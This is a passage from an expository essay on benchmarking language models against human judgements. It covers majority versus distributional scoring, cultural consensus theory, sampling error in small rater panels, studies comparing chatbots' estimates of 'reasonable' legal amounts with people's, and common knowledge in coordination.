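Nguyen and colleagues compared the model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. If someone matched the majority on 41 statements and the model matched it on 38, the person scores higher, 82 percent to 76 percent. Repeating this for all 2,046 people gives the share of people the model outscores. Nguyen and colleagues used a score that also counts predictions, but the method works for agreement alone.

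Chance and a possible human advantage both affect what a model's position among people means. Some of the apparent spread among people is luck, because a score from 50 answers has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points when the true rate is 80 percent. People may also have an advantage because the majority consists of human votes. If a person's own vote counts towards the majority on a panel of 23, and a statement divides the population evenly, the other 22 will split 11 to 11 about 17 percent of the time, and this person's vote will then decide the majority. Someone who tossed a coin for such statements would therefore match the majority 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model doing the same. Nguyen and colleagues tried an alternative formulation to account for this advantage, and their results still held.

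### Recovering a key from agreement

Anthropologists faced a similar problem long before language models. A fieldworker who asks villagers about plants or diseases often gets conflicting answers and does not know which villagers are well informed. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both the villagers' knowledge and the correct answers from the pattern of agreement, a method known as cultural consensus theory. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* explains that, in the right conditions, one could recover a test's lost answer key from the answers of knowledgeable people.

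The theory assumes that every question has one answer that is correct in the respondents' culture. A respondent knows it with probability D, called their competence, and otherwise guesses at random among L options. So

P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

With five options and a D of 0.7, a respondent gets 70 percent right through knowledge and another 6 percent by luck.

Two respondents can give the same answer because both know it, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because both guess and happen to coincide. Adding up the probabilities gives

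P(same answer) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

The fieldworker can observe how often two people give the same answer. Call that share M. Solving for the competences gives

D₁D₂ = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1)

which for true-or-false questions is 2M − 1. One pair of people yields only the product of their competences, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to find all three values. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer 200 true-or-false questions.

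| Pair | Same answer | M | Product of competences (2M − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 154 | 0.770 | 0.54 |
| Ana and Carla | 145 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Ben and Carla | 130 | 0.650 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's competence: 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81. Ana's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Ben's 0.6 and Carla's 0.5. This calculation doesn't require looking up any correct answers. With more respondents, there are more equations than unknowns and, because of chance, no set of competences fits them all exactly, so Romney and colleagues compute the set that fits best overall.

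The next step is to infer the correct answers, giving more weight to competent respondents. Including lucky guesses, Ana is right 95 percent of the time, Ben 80 percent and Carla 75 percent. Suppose Ana answers "false" to a question and the other two answer "true". If the correct answer is "true", the probability of this pattern is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.030. If it is "false", the probability is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0475. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "false" is 0.0475 / 0.0775, or 61 percent. Under the theory, Ana's answer is therefore more probable than the majority's, although her answer gets more weight only because she agreed with the others on other questions.

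Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they computed from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those based on the real answers, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It missed the statement that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most of the students marked "true", although the star was Kirk Douglas. Even with four students, two of them poorly informed, the method got 37 answers right.

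The method also needs few people. Nine respondents with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to classify 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent confidence. If the average is 0.5, it takes 23 respondents, which is also the average number of ratings per statement in Nguyen and colleagues' survey. But these figures hold only if the respondents share one set of answers, an assumption Romney and colleagues could test.

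Romney and colleagues used data from a Guatemalan town where people had sorted 27 diseases in two ways. When 24 people sorted them into contagious and not contagious, one underlying factor explained 69 percent of the variation in agreement and the next explained 8 percent. One would expect this pattern if people differ only in how well they know a shared set of answers. In the other task, 23 people sorted the diseases by whether they need "hot" or "cold" remedies, a distinction from the region's traditional medicine. The first two factors then explained 23 and 20 percent. They concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared belief about which diseases need which kind of remedy. Counting votes would still have produced a majority for every disease, although seven of the 27 votes were 12 to 11.

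Counting votes therefore always produces a standard, even where the population has no common view. The Guatemalan majorities about hot and cold remedies, for example, would be close to noise as a standard for scoring models. Nguyen and colleagues' collection may have the same problem, because it mixes plain facts with aphorisms on which people split almost evenly.

A shared belief can also be wrong, even when the method identifies it with high confidence. In the contagion data, the method identified the category the town believes each disease belongs to with more than 99.99 percent confidence. Yet 17 of the 24 respondents called polio "not contagious", although the virus passes from person to person.

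Cultural consensus theory is better suited to words. James Boster, another anthropologist whose work Romney and colleagues discuss, walked Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asked them what kind each plant was. Women agreed with one another more than men did. The people who agreed most with the group were also the most consistent when retested, and Boster inferred that they knew more about manioc. This inference is safe because a plant's name is what knowledgeable speakers call it, but a virus can be harmful even if everyone agrees that it is harmless.

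Finally, the calculation can count a shared habit as knowledge. Suppose two respondents know nothing and answer "true" to every question. They agree every time, so M is 1, the product of their estimated competences is 1, and both are rated as perfect experts. Romney and colleagues assume that guesses are unbiased, and they suggest another measure of agreement for cases where this is doubtful. They also assume that respondents answer independently of one another. Language models trained on similar text would probably violate that assumption, so a tester should not treat agreement among ten models like agreement among ten people who answered independently.

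### Majority, expert and target keys

Psychologists have long argued over the majority standard in tests of emotional intelligence. A typical question shows a photograph of a face and asks how much fear or happiness it expresses. Test makers have scored answers with three kinds of key. A consensus key gives credit according to how many people in a large sample chose the same answer, so an answer chosen by 60 percent might earn 0.6 points. An expert key does the same with a panel of specialists. A target key uses the feelings reported by the person in the photograph or the author of a described experience.

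Consensus and expert scoring keys can be very close. In 2003 John Mayer, Peter Salovey and colleagues compared them for the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, the best-known test of this kind, using 21 emotion researchers as the experts. Across 705 possible answers, the share of experts who chose each answer correlated at 0.91 with the share of the general sample who chose it. The keys for an earlier test by Mayer, Salovey and David Caruso had agreed less well. Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews gave that test to about 700 US Air Force trainees and reported in 2001 that the two keys led to contradictory findings. Two of the earlier test's own authors had supplied its expert key, so the larger panel in 2003 probably explains some of the improvement.

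A high correlation between the keys could mean that ordinary people are good at reading emotions, or that the experts share the public's conventions about what a frightened face looks like. A target key could help to decide between these explanations because it comes from the person whose face is shown, who has better access to the feeling. It is also imperfect, because people misjudge or hide their emotions and a face may not show what the person feels.

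Critics also object that a consensus key rules out truly hard questions, which in an ordinary intelligence test are the ones only a few people solve. If only 10 percent of people notice that a smile is forced, the key gives them the lowest marks. The test can be used to identify people who misread what nearly everyone can see, but not people with exceptional insight. Defenders answer that emotional expression is partly a social code, so someone who reads it differently from everyone else is misreading it. This is plausible for a thumbs-up but less so for a forced smile, because the person smiling knows it is forced even if most observers miss it.

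Language models have done well on tests with several kinds of answer key. Xuena Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 outscored 89 percent of people on a test of emotional understanding whose key was the average answer of several hundred adults. Because this key favours typical answers, a model that has learned from many people's writing may outscore most individuals without understanding any one person better. But in 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five tests with keys based largely on theory and expert judgement instead of average answers, and the models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people.

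Situational judgement tests, which employers use in hiring, describe a difficulty at work and ask for the best response. Experts, such as experienced supervisors, usually decide which answers are correct. In a 2024 study by Justin Mittelstädt and colleagues, three of five chatbots did significantly better than a group of 276 people on such a test.

Most of the 35 models Nguyen and colleagues tested, by contrast, fell below the human median on their combined score. The choice of questions may explain much of this difference. Makers of emotional intelligence tests tend to drop questions on which good respondents disagree, whereas Nguyen and colleagues kept statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up".

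### When a panel misses its own population's majority

Of the 21 people asked about that statement, 12 agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed and so lost a mark, but it would have gained one if two of those 12 had disagreed. With so few respondents, the share of the population that agrees could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 75 percent, so we can't tell whether Claude 3 Opus was in the minority.

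The risk is easy to calculate for a panel of 23 people drawn at random. If 55 percent of the population agree with a statement, the panel gets the majority wrong when 11 or fewer of its members agree:

P(wrong majority) = Σ C(23, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45²³⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 11 ≈ 0.313

C(23, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 23. The panel votes the wrong way about three times in ten. As with the five-person answer keys, the risk falls as opinion becomes less divided.

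| Population that agrees | Chance that a panel of 23 has the wrong majority |
|---|---|
| 55% | 31% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 70% | 2% |

Getting the risk below 5 percent when support is 55 percent would take a panel of about 270 people. That would be expensive for all 4,407 statements, so a tester who can afford it for only some should choose the statements with the closest votes.

When the majority in a sample differs from the majority in the population, the scores of all respondents are affected. At 55 percent support, a model that gives the population's majority answer is marked correct 69 percent of the time, and a model that gives the opposite answer is marked correct 31 percent of the time. Sampling error thus reduces the expected gap between the two models on such a statement from 100 points to about 37, without reversing it. Over thousands of statements, the better model will still tend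 to score higher, but its score will understate how often it agrees with the population.

Half of the raters are enough for a majority, so an 11-to-11 split counts as "agree". If opinion is evenly divided, a panel of 22 will record a majority for "agree" 58 percent of the time. This small bias favours respondents who tend to say yes.

### The respondent who knows better

Adding raters would not stop the majority standard from marking a herpetologist wrong for rejecting the rattlesnake myth. If 73 percent of a population believe the myth, a majority of a 23-person panel will endorse it about 99 times in 100, and a larger panel will do so even more reliably. Cultural consensus theory would not solve the problem either, because it gives more weight to people who agree with others. If all the questions were about popular myths, it would give a lone expert the lowest competence score on the panel.

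In Nguyen and colleagues' collection, knowing better than the majority can explain only a small part of the disagreement between models and people. If the majority is wrong about 5 percent of the 1,602 statements that raters classified as facts, a model that always knew the truth would disagree with the majority on about 80 statements, less than 2 percent of the collection. GPT-5 disagreed on more than 1,200, so most of its disagreements must have other causes, unless people are wrong about everyday facts far more than 5 percent of the time. On a collection of popular misconceptions, however, the best-informed model would score lowest under the same standard.

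A defender of the majority standard can reply that the test measures common sense, not knowledge. Most people lack the herpetologist's expert knowledge, so by definition it isn't common, and other tests can measure it. This reply is fair as a point about words. Berger and Luckmann's sociologist studies what passes for knowledge, and a consensus score reasonably measures how much of it a respondent accepts.

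The reply works best where people's agreement creates the thing they agree about. If everyone in a town queues on the left, a visitor who queues on the right is making a mistake and has no knowledge of queuing that the townspeople lack. Agreement also determines the names of manioc plants.

Agreement with the majority works less well as a standard for opinions. Someone who would happily travel with a person they do not love does not obviously lack common sense, even if most people would refuse. A low consensus score on opinions shows only that the respondent's views are unusual.

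For facts, the reply saves the definition but makes a high score less desirable, since few people want a chatbot that accepts a medical myth because most of its users do. The functional account does not require a chatbot to do so. A herpetologist talking with nurses who believe the myth needs to know that they believe it in order to explain why they should still take an adult snake's bite seriously. Sharing the belief would make the herpetologist worse at this. A test made up only of the question "Do you agree?" does not measure knowledge of what others believe.

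## One majority answer or the whole spread of opinion, and whose

In Nguyen and colleagues' survey, 12 of 21 people, or 57 percent, agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Suppose that 99 percent agree that "A ball is round". The majority answer to both statements is "agree", so a model that disagrees loses the same mark on each, even though 43 percent of people share its answer about success and only 1 percent share its answer about balls.

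### Scoring against the whole distribution

A tester can keep this information by comparing the share of people who gave each answer with the probability the model assigns to it. One common measure is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |share of people − model's probability|

The sum runs over all possible answers. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If 57 percent of people agree and 43 percent disagree, a model that always says "agree" is at a distance of ½ × (|0.57 − 1| + |0.43 − 0|) = 0.43 from the human distribution. A model that says "agree" 60 percent of the time is at a distance of 0.03. In a crowd of 100 silicon samples, 43 would have to change their answer to match the human distribution in the first case and 3 in the second.

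| | Distance if 57% of people agree | Distance if 99% of people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always says "agree" | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Model that says "agree" 60% of the time | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The majority standard cannot tell these two models apart, because "agree" is the likelier answer for both.

Small panels also affect distances less. On a panel of 23, one changed vote can reverse the majority, and so reverse every model's mark, but it changes a distance by at most 0.04. A small panel still limits precision. If 57 percent of the population agree, the share who agree on a random panel of 23 will differ from that figure by about 8 percentage points on average, so even a model that matched the population exactly would be about 0.08 away from the panel on average.

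Nguyen and colleagues compare silicon samples with people too, but by correlation instead of distance. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, used total variation distance to test 45 models on 20 collections of survey questions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and similar tasks, with participants from more than 130 countries. They turn the distance into a score that is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than giving every option the same probability:

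score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal split's distance from people)

For the statement about success, an equal split is 0.07 away from people's answers, so the model that says "agree" 60 percent of the time scores 57 and the one that always agrees scores −514. To avoid such extreme values, Hu and colleagues divide by the equal split's average distance across the whole collection instead of its distance for the single question.

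The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and slightly lower, 39.5, when it reasoned before answering. Ten models scored below zero, so assuming an equal split every time would have matched people's answers more closely than those models did.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. They measured how divided people were by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

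entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share who say yes. A 99 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.08 and a 57 to 43 split has 0.99. Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as opinion became more divided, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 (a 76 to 24 split on a yes-or-no question), and turned into a loss beyond that. Hu and colleagues explain this by the aim of the training, which rewards a single best reply and so concentrates the model's probability on one answer.

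The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues read the untuned models' token probabilities but asked the tuned ones to write out percentages, a method on which tuned models do better. A model that writes "57 percent would agree" is predicting what people say, whereas a model that agrees in 57 of 100 attempts is giving its own answers with a human-like spread. A tester can measure the distance from people in both cases, but the two distances measure different abilities.

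A model that closely matches people's answers on published surveys may also not match them on new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that an earlier study found human-like moral judgements because it used scenarios whose wording is common in training data. On this view, a subtle change of wording could make models' judgements differ from people's.

### Disagreement as information or as error

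Distributional scoring accepts every human answer as given. The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty gave a reason for this in 2013, arguing that disagreement among annotators (people who label data) can reveal that the material is vague or ambiguous. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the usual effort to minimise disagreement rests on the false assumption that every item has one true label. People may also disagree because the question is subjective or because several answers are plausible.

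Some disagreement among annotators persists when many more people judge the same items. Researchers have checked this with natural language inference, in which people read a text and decide whether a second sentence is true, false or undetermined given that text. One team collected 100 judgements for each of about 3,000 items on which the original annotators had not agreed well, and most of these items remained divided. If the disagreement came only from occasional slips, nearly everyone in the larger panel would have chosen the same answer.

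But some of the disagreement is error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate errors from genuine differences of opinion. They had four annotators label 500 items and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

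In one item, the text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and annotators judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text leaves this open, one that it follows, and one that the text contradicts it. On second reading, the last two both rejected their own explanations, so only the first answer remained and the apparent three-way split of opinion was due to two mistakes.

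On this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, about 15 percent. Agreement among the annotators (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only explanations that their writers still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept those that most of the other annotators accepted. Even then, an item had 1.28 acceptable labels on average, so some of the variation was genuine.

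These proportions probably do not apply to ordinary statements, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues picked items already known to divide people. Their method may also overstate error, since an annotator with an unusual but sensible reading could give it up after seeing three colleagues disagree. But the distinction between mistakes and real disagreement still applies. Someone who clicked "no" on "A ball is round" by accident would take it back, while someone who was thinking of rugby balls would not. A survey that records only the clicks counts both as dissent, and a model can match it perfectly only by reproducing the accidents too.

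### Requiring a match only where people agree

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GrowLoop*, propose a compromise for a different task, judging how human a chatbot's replies sound. Their panel of experts rated each reply and was unanimous on only about half. An AI judge must give the same rating as the experts where they all agree, but where they differ it only has to stay within the range of reasonable opinion. That range can include a rating that no expert gave, because a small panel can miss a sensible one.

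The rule, applied to common sense, would require a model to accept that a ball is round but let it take either side about showing up. This seems fairer than marking a model down for siding with 43 percent of people. But a yes-or-no question tests nothing if both answers are acceptable, so a test made of such questions could no longer use any statement that divides people.

The tester also has to decide how much agreement is enough. Unanimity is too strict for large panels. If everyone accepts a statement but each person has a 2 percent chance of clicking the wrong button, a panel of 23 will be unanimous only 63 percent of the time (0.98²³). The tester would then mistake more than a third of such statements for matters of opinion. Requiring 21 of 23 votes would avoid most of these mistakes.

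The rule works better for questions with many possible answers. If the question is how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, 24 and 48 may both be acceptable while zero is not. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, as courts have long tried to do.

### Between what people do and what they ought to do

In American negligence law, people who cause an injury are generally liable if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Legal scholars disagree about whether "reasonable" describes what people usually do or what they ought to do. Common practice alone cannot be the test. In the 1932 case of the T. J. Hooper, a tugboat without a working radio to receive storm warnings, a US court held that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, as Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues recount in *The Nature of Reasonableness*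 (2025).

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested how ordinary people use the word "reasonable". In the experiment closest to legal practice, 217 people recruited online estimated thirteen quantities, such as the delay before a criminal trial. Different groups estimated the average, ideal, reasonable, or legally reasonable amount, the last after reading about what jurors do. For the trial delay, the mean estimates were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable. The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for eleven of the thirteen quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance.

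Twelve of the thirteen legally reasonable amounts lay on the same side of the ideal as the average. If people had reached these figures by compromising between different ideals, without regard for what is usual, the reasonable amount should have fallen above the mean ideal about as often as below it. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) adds that research so far also counts against the idea that ordinary people judge reasonableness by intuitively weighing costs and benefits.

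A model could therefore state exactly how long trials take, or how long they should take, and still be wrong about what people consider reasonable. To test for this, a tester has to ask people directly what they consider reasonable. The "average" in these experiments is also only what people believe is usual, which may differ from court records.

### Twenty-six models on 25 questions

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models Tobia's thirteen legal questions and twelve new ones, such as how long a police traffic stop should take and how long a 12-year-old can stay home alone. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount and the rest estimated the ideal one. Nobody estimated the average, so the study cannot show whether the models' answers fall between average and ideal as people's do. The models came from six companies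 and dated from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question 20 times, with a number and no reasoning.

After removing extreme answers, Patel and colleagues pooled the models' answers and compared them with the answers of the people who had judged what was reasonable. The overall distribution differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, the spread on 20, and the tendency to give higher or lower numbers on 19. The size of these differences is more informative than their significance. With about 500 model answers per question, even small differences can be significant, and the tests treat 20 answers from the same model as if they came from 20 independent respondents.

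Patel and colleagues measured how much the two groups' overall distributions differed with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of each group's answers that fall at or below any given number. It exceeded 0.5 on only four questions. The highest value, 0.78, was for a question about how long the government can detain an immigrant before deportation. The table shows the median answers to six questions on which models and people differed.

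| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Likelihood that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

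Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgement and that no typical answer is wildly different. That is fair for most of the questions but hard to accept for detention, where the difference is ninefold. They also see signs that the models favour governments and corporations, though they did not design the questions to test this. Some of the models' answers may come from knowledge of the law. US immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, so the models may have recalled that rule where people gave an opinion.

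The models' answers were also more uniform than people's. Patel and colleagues measured this by the median distance between a group's answers and the group's median. Of the 22 questions for which they report this distance, the models varied less than people on 13, more on five and equally on four. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park, the distance was $75 for people and zero for the models, most of which answered $50. The clearest exception was a question about how far a used car's true mileage can differ from its odometer reading, where the distance was 2,000 miles for the models and 100 for people.

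Nearly all the models answered 24 hours on landlord notice, which was also the median answer when Tobia and colleagues asked Americans what notice is legally reasonable. The models would get full marks on a test that scored only the typical answer, but scoring the whole distribution would show that they lack the human spread. The missing spread hardly matters to a tenant who wants a rule of thumb. It would matter a great deal if courts used models in place of jurors, a possibility Patel and colleagues discuss, because the models would already agree and have nothing to deliberate.

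Finally, Patel and colleagues compared the models' pattern of answers across all 25 questions with the patterns of different groups of people. The models' answers were closer to those of men than women, white people than others, people aged 45 and over than younger people, and people with a bachelor's degree than those without. These differences are small, and the largest is for education. A simulated set of answers from graduates would be closer to the models' answers than a simulated set from non-graduates about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if education made no difference.

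All four differences are statistically significant, but this means little because Patel and colleagues created thousands of simulated respondents by recombining the answers of about 250 real ones. With enough simulated respondents, almost any difference becomes significant. The groups also differed little. On single questions, Patel and colleagues found reliable differences in only three cases, such as men naming higher permit prices than women. The evidence that models lean towards some groups is therefore suggestive at best.

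### Which people

Tobia and colleagues repeated the reasonableness experiment with 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine countries, the legally reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85 percent of the 33 questions. In India this held for only 30 percent. The Indian answers were odd in other ways too. For example, the "ideal" share of bullied schoolchildren was higher than the "average" share, which looks more like a misunderstanding than a cultural difference.

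The amounts varied widely. German participants put reasonable notice from a landlord at 48 hours, and American participants put it at 24. The reasonable number of loud events per year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood was 20 in Italy and 10 in the United States. Tobia and colleagues warn against reading national attitudes into these figures, because they recruited people differently in each country (the Lithuanian participants were about 20 years old on average, the Dutch about 46) and some differences come from translation. Still, an answer key made from one of these samples would mark typical answers from another as wrong.

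Some answers differ between places because the facts differ. "December is cold" is true in Helsinki and false in Sydney, and people in both cities can agree on this once someone names the city. In a worldwide vote, "true" would win because nearly nine in ten people live in the northern hemisphere, and Australians who correctly answered "false" for their own country would be marked wrong. As with the Japanese rule about shoes, a tester should name the place and use truth as the standard.

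Global PIQA, a benchmark from 2025, takes this approach to everyday knowledge. More than 300 researchers wrote its questions by hand in over 100 languages, and many concern local foods, customs and traditions. Leading models did well overall, but accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with less text available for training. A model that does not know how people in a region prepare a local dish lacks knowledge rather than holding a different opinion about cooking.

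Beliefs that vary by group are harder to handle, because specifying the country does not determine the answer. Suppose a country splits 57 to 43 on whether hell exists. Everyone's friends and neighbours might be divided in roughly that proportion, or a religious group that makes up 57 percent of the population might all believe in hell while everyone else does not. A model that says "yes" 57 percent of the time matches the country in both cases. But in the second case, its rate of "yes" answers is 43 percentage points below the religious group's and 57 points above everyone else's, so it represents neither.

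Hu and colleagues tested for knowledge of such divisions by having five leading models estimate the answers of particular groups, such as people of a certain age or religion, on questions where groups differ most. All five did worse than when they estimated the general population's answers to the same questions, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious people are (9.9 points) and by political views (5.0), and smallest for gender (1.2). A model can therefore estimate a whole country's answers well but those of groups within it poorly.

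A tester can report a model's distance from each of several populations instead of choosing one. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) does this with the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was closest to the answers from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. These distances describe the model without declaring any country's answer correct. Anyone who needs a single score still has to choose a population, and the choice should depend on what the model is for. For example, a chatbot that advises German tenants on what to expect from a landlord should take into account that Germans may consider 24 hours' notice too short.

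## Predicting what other people believe as the standard

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place. Many respondents were students, and a large share of them chose the information desk at Grand Central Station. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling explained that most students in New England attended men's or women's colleges, couples often met in New York, and their trains arrived at Grand Central. Students he asked in later years almost never gave that answer.

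Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it. "The information desk" is the right answer if the other person gives it too, even though it is not a true statement about New York and need not be anyone's favourite place. A student who chose it today would probably miss the other person, who would go somewhere else.

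Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues separated this skill from ordinary preference in a 2010 experiment, which Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, later repeated with models. People in Amsterdam and Nottingham chose from short lists under three instructions. They had to pick an option for themselves, guess what another participant would choose, or coordinate with a partner who was trying to match them. The researchers measured agreement with an index:

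index = number of options × probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer

The index is about 1 when choices are random and 5 when everyone agrees on one of five options. In Nottingham, the average was 1.20 when participants picked for themselves, 1.98 when they guessed and 2.18 when they tried to coordinate. On a question about times of the week, their own picks spread over all five options, but most chose Saturday night when they had to guess or coordinate. Participants therefore knew something about one another that could not be learned by counting their own preferences.

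### When two people know a fact and still cannot use it

The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969) to explain lasting arrangements such as the meanings of words. Drivers keep to the right because they expect other drivers to do so and expect those drivers to expect the same of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) presents Lewis's account, a convention rests on common knowledge, which requires more than each person knowing the relevant facts.

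An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) helps show why. Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow. Suppose the two men usually have lunch at a café, but have agreed to go to Betty's favourite restaurant whenever she is in town, and cannot reach each other before lunch. As far as Fred can tell, Barney does not know Betty is coming and will go to the café, so Fred goes there too. Barney reasons the same way, so neither man meets Betty at the restaurant.

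Now suppose Fred sees the message on Barney's screen. Fred knows that Barney knows, but Barney still thinks Fred has heard nothing. Barney will therefore go to the café, and Fred, realizing this, will join him there. If Barney also secretly sees Fred's message, each man knows that the other knows, but each still thinks the other is unaware of this. The same problem recurs at every further step as long as one of them thinks the chain of knowledge ends there. A single email addressed to both men solves it because each can see that the other received it.

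People do not work through endless layers of who knows what. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people track a few layers and treat anything that happens in public as common knowledge. Participants in their two studies inferred very deep mutual understanding from public events, though they sometimes inferred too much or confused who knew what.

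Two speakers' common ground is the information they can rely on in this way. Stalnaker (2002) describes it as background information they presume they share. Even simple phrases depend on it. Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016), in *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, retell an example from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, in which someone mentions "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". Even if both speaker and listener know which film is on, a listener who thinks the speaker has the wrong film in mind will take the remark to be about that other film.

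Clark and Marshall also described common ground that comes from belonging to a community. People who live in Paris expect one another to know where the Eiffel Tower is, even if they have never met. Strangers rely on common sense in much the same way, and the question "Would most people agree?" tests whether a respondent knows which beliefs it includes.

Common ground can also be false. Two people who both think Napoleon was Greek, and know this about each other, can talk about him without misunderstanding. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" because nothing guarantees that such knowledge is true. A tester can therefore reward a model for knowing that people hold a false belief, such as the rattlesnake myth, without rewarding it for holding that belief.

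The question covers only the first step of the chain, however, and better prediction alone would not solve every coordination problem. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) gives the example of an author who hands a colleague a copy of a new book, perhaps as a present, perhaps only to show it. The colleague has to guess what the author means, and the author has to guess how the colleague will take it, so each prediction depends on the other. Chater and colleagues suggest that people avoid this circularity by asking what they would agree on if they could discuss it.

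### How to score a prediction

The simplest method is to ask, as Nguyen and colleagues do, whether most people would agree with a statement. A respondent's awareness score is the share of majority answers they predict correctly. But because each prediction is yes or no, the score doesn't measure whether respondents know how large the majority is. A respondent who thinks 51 percent of people believe the rattlesnake myth gets the same mark as one who thinks 99 percent do.

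Asking for a percentage avoids this. If 73 percent believe the myth and a model estimates 60 percent, its error is 13 percentage points. The mean absolute error is the average of these errors over many statements.

A tester can also treat the estimate as a forecast of each person's answer. That calls for a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

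Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The sum runs over N people, and the outcome is 1 for someone who agrees and 0 for someone who does not. Lower scores are better. With 73 percent agreeing, a forecast of 0.60 scores

0.73 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.27 × (0.60 − 0)² = 0.214

A forecast of 0.73 gets the best possible Brier score, 0.197. A forecast that is off by 0.13 scores worse by 0.13², the square of its error. The 0.197 comes from disagreement among the people themselves, so Brier scores are comparable only between respondents who judged the same statements.

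Squaring the differences keeps forecasters from improving their scores by exaggerating every majority. If the tester averaged the plain differences between the forecast and each person's answer, the accurate forecast of 0.73 would score 0.39, worse than the 0.27 for a forecast of 1.

### How badly people predict one another

In a classic 1993 study of pluralistic ignorance, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students to rate how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus, on a scale from 1 to 11. Their own ratings averaged a little over 5, but they put the average student at about 7. If they rated themselves honestly, they overestimated how comfortable their peers were. Some may have understated their own comfort to sound responsible, which would exaggerate the gap. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human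 Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) reports that Prentice and Miller varied the order of the questions, so the order does not explain the gap. The students also overestimated how alike their peers were.

Such a mistake can last because people see what others say and do, not what they think. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance*, using a mathematical model in which everyone privately knows the truth but dislikes disagreeing with their neighbours. The group can still settle on a falsehood. If nobody states the truth at the start, no pattern of contacts between people guarantees that the group will settle on it.

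The false consensus effect is a different error, in which people who hold a view or make a choice think it is more common than other people think it is. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 percent of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33 percent, so at least one group was wrong.

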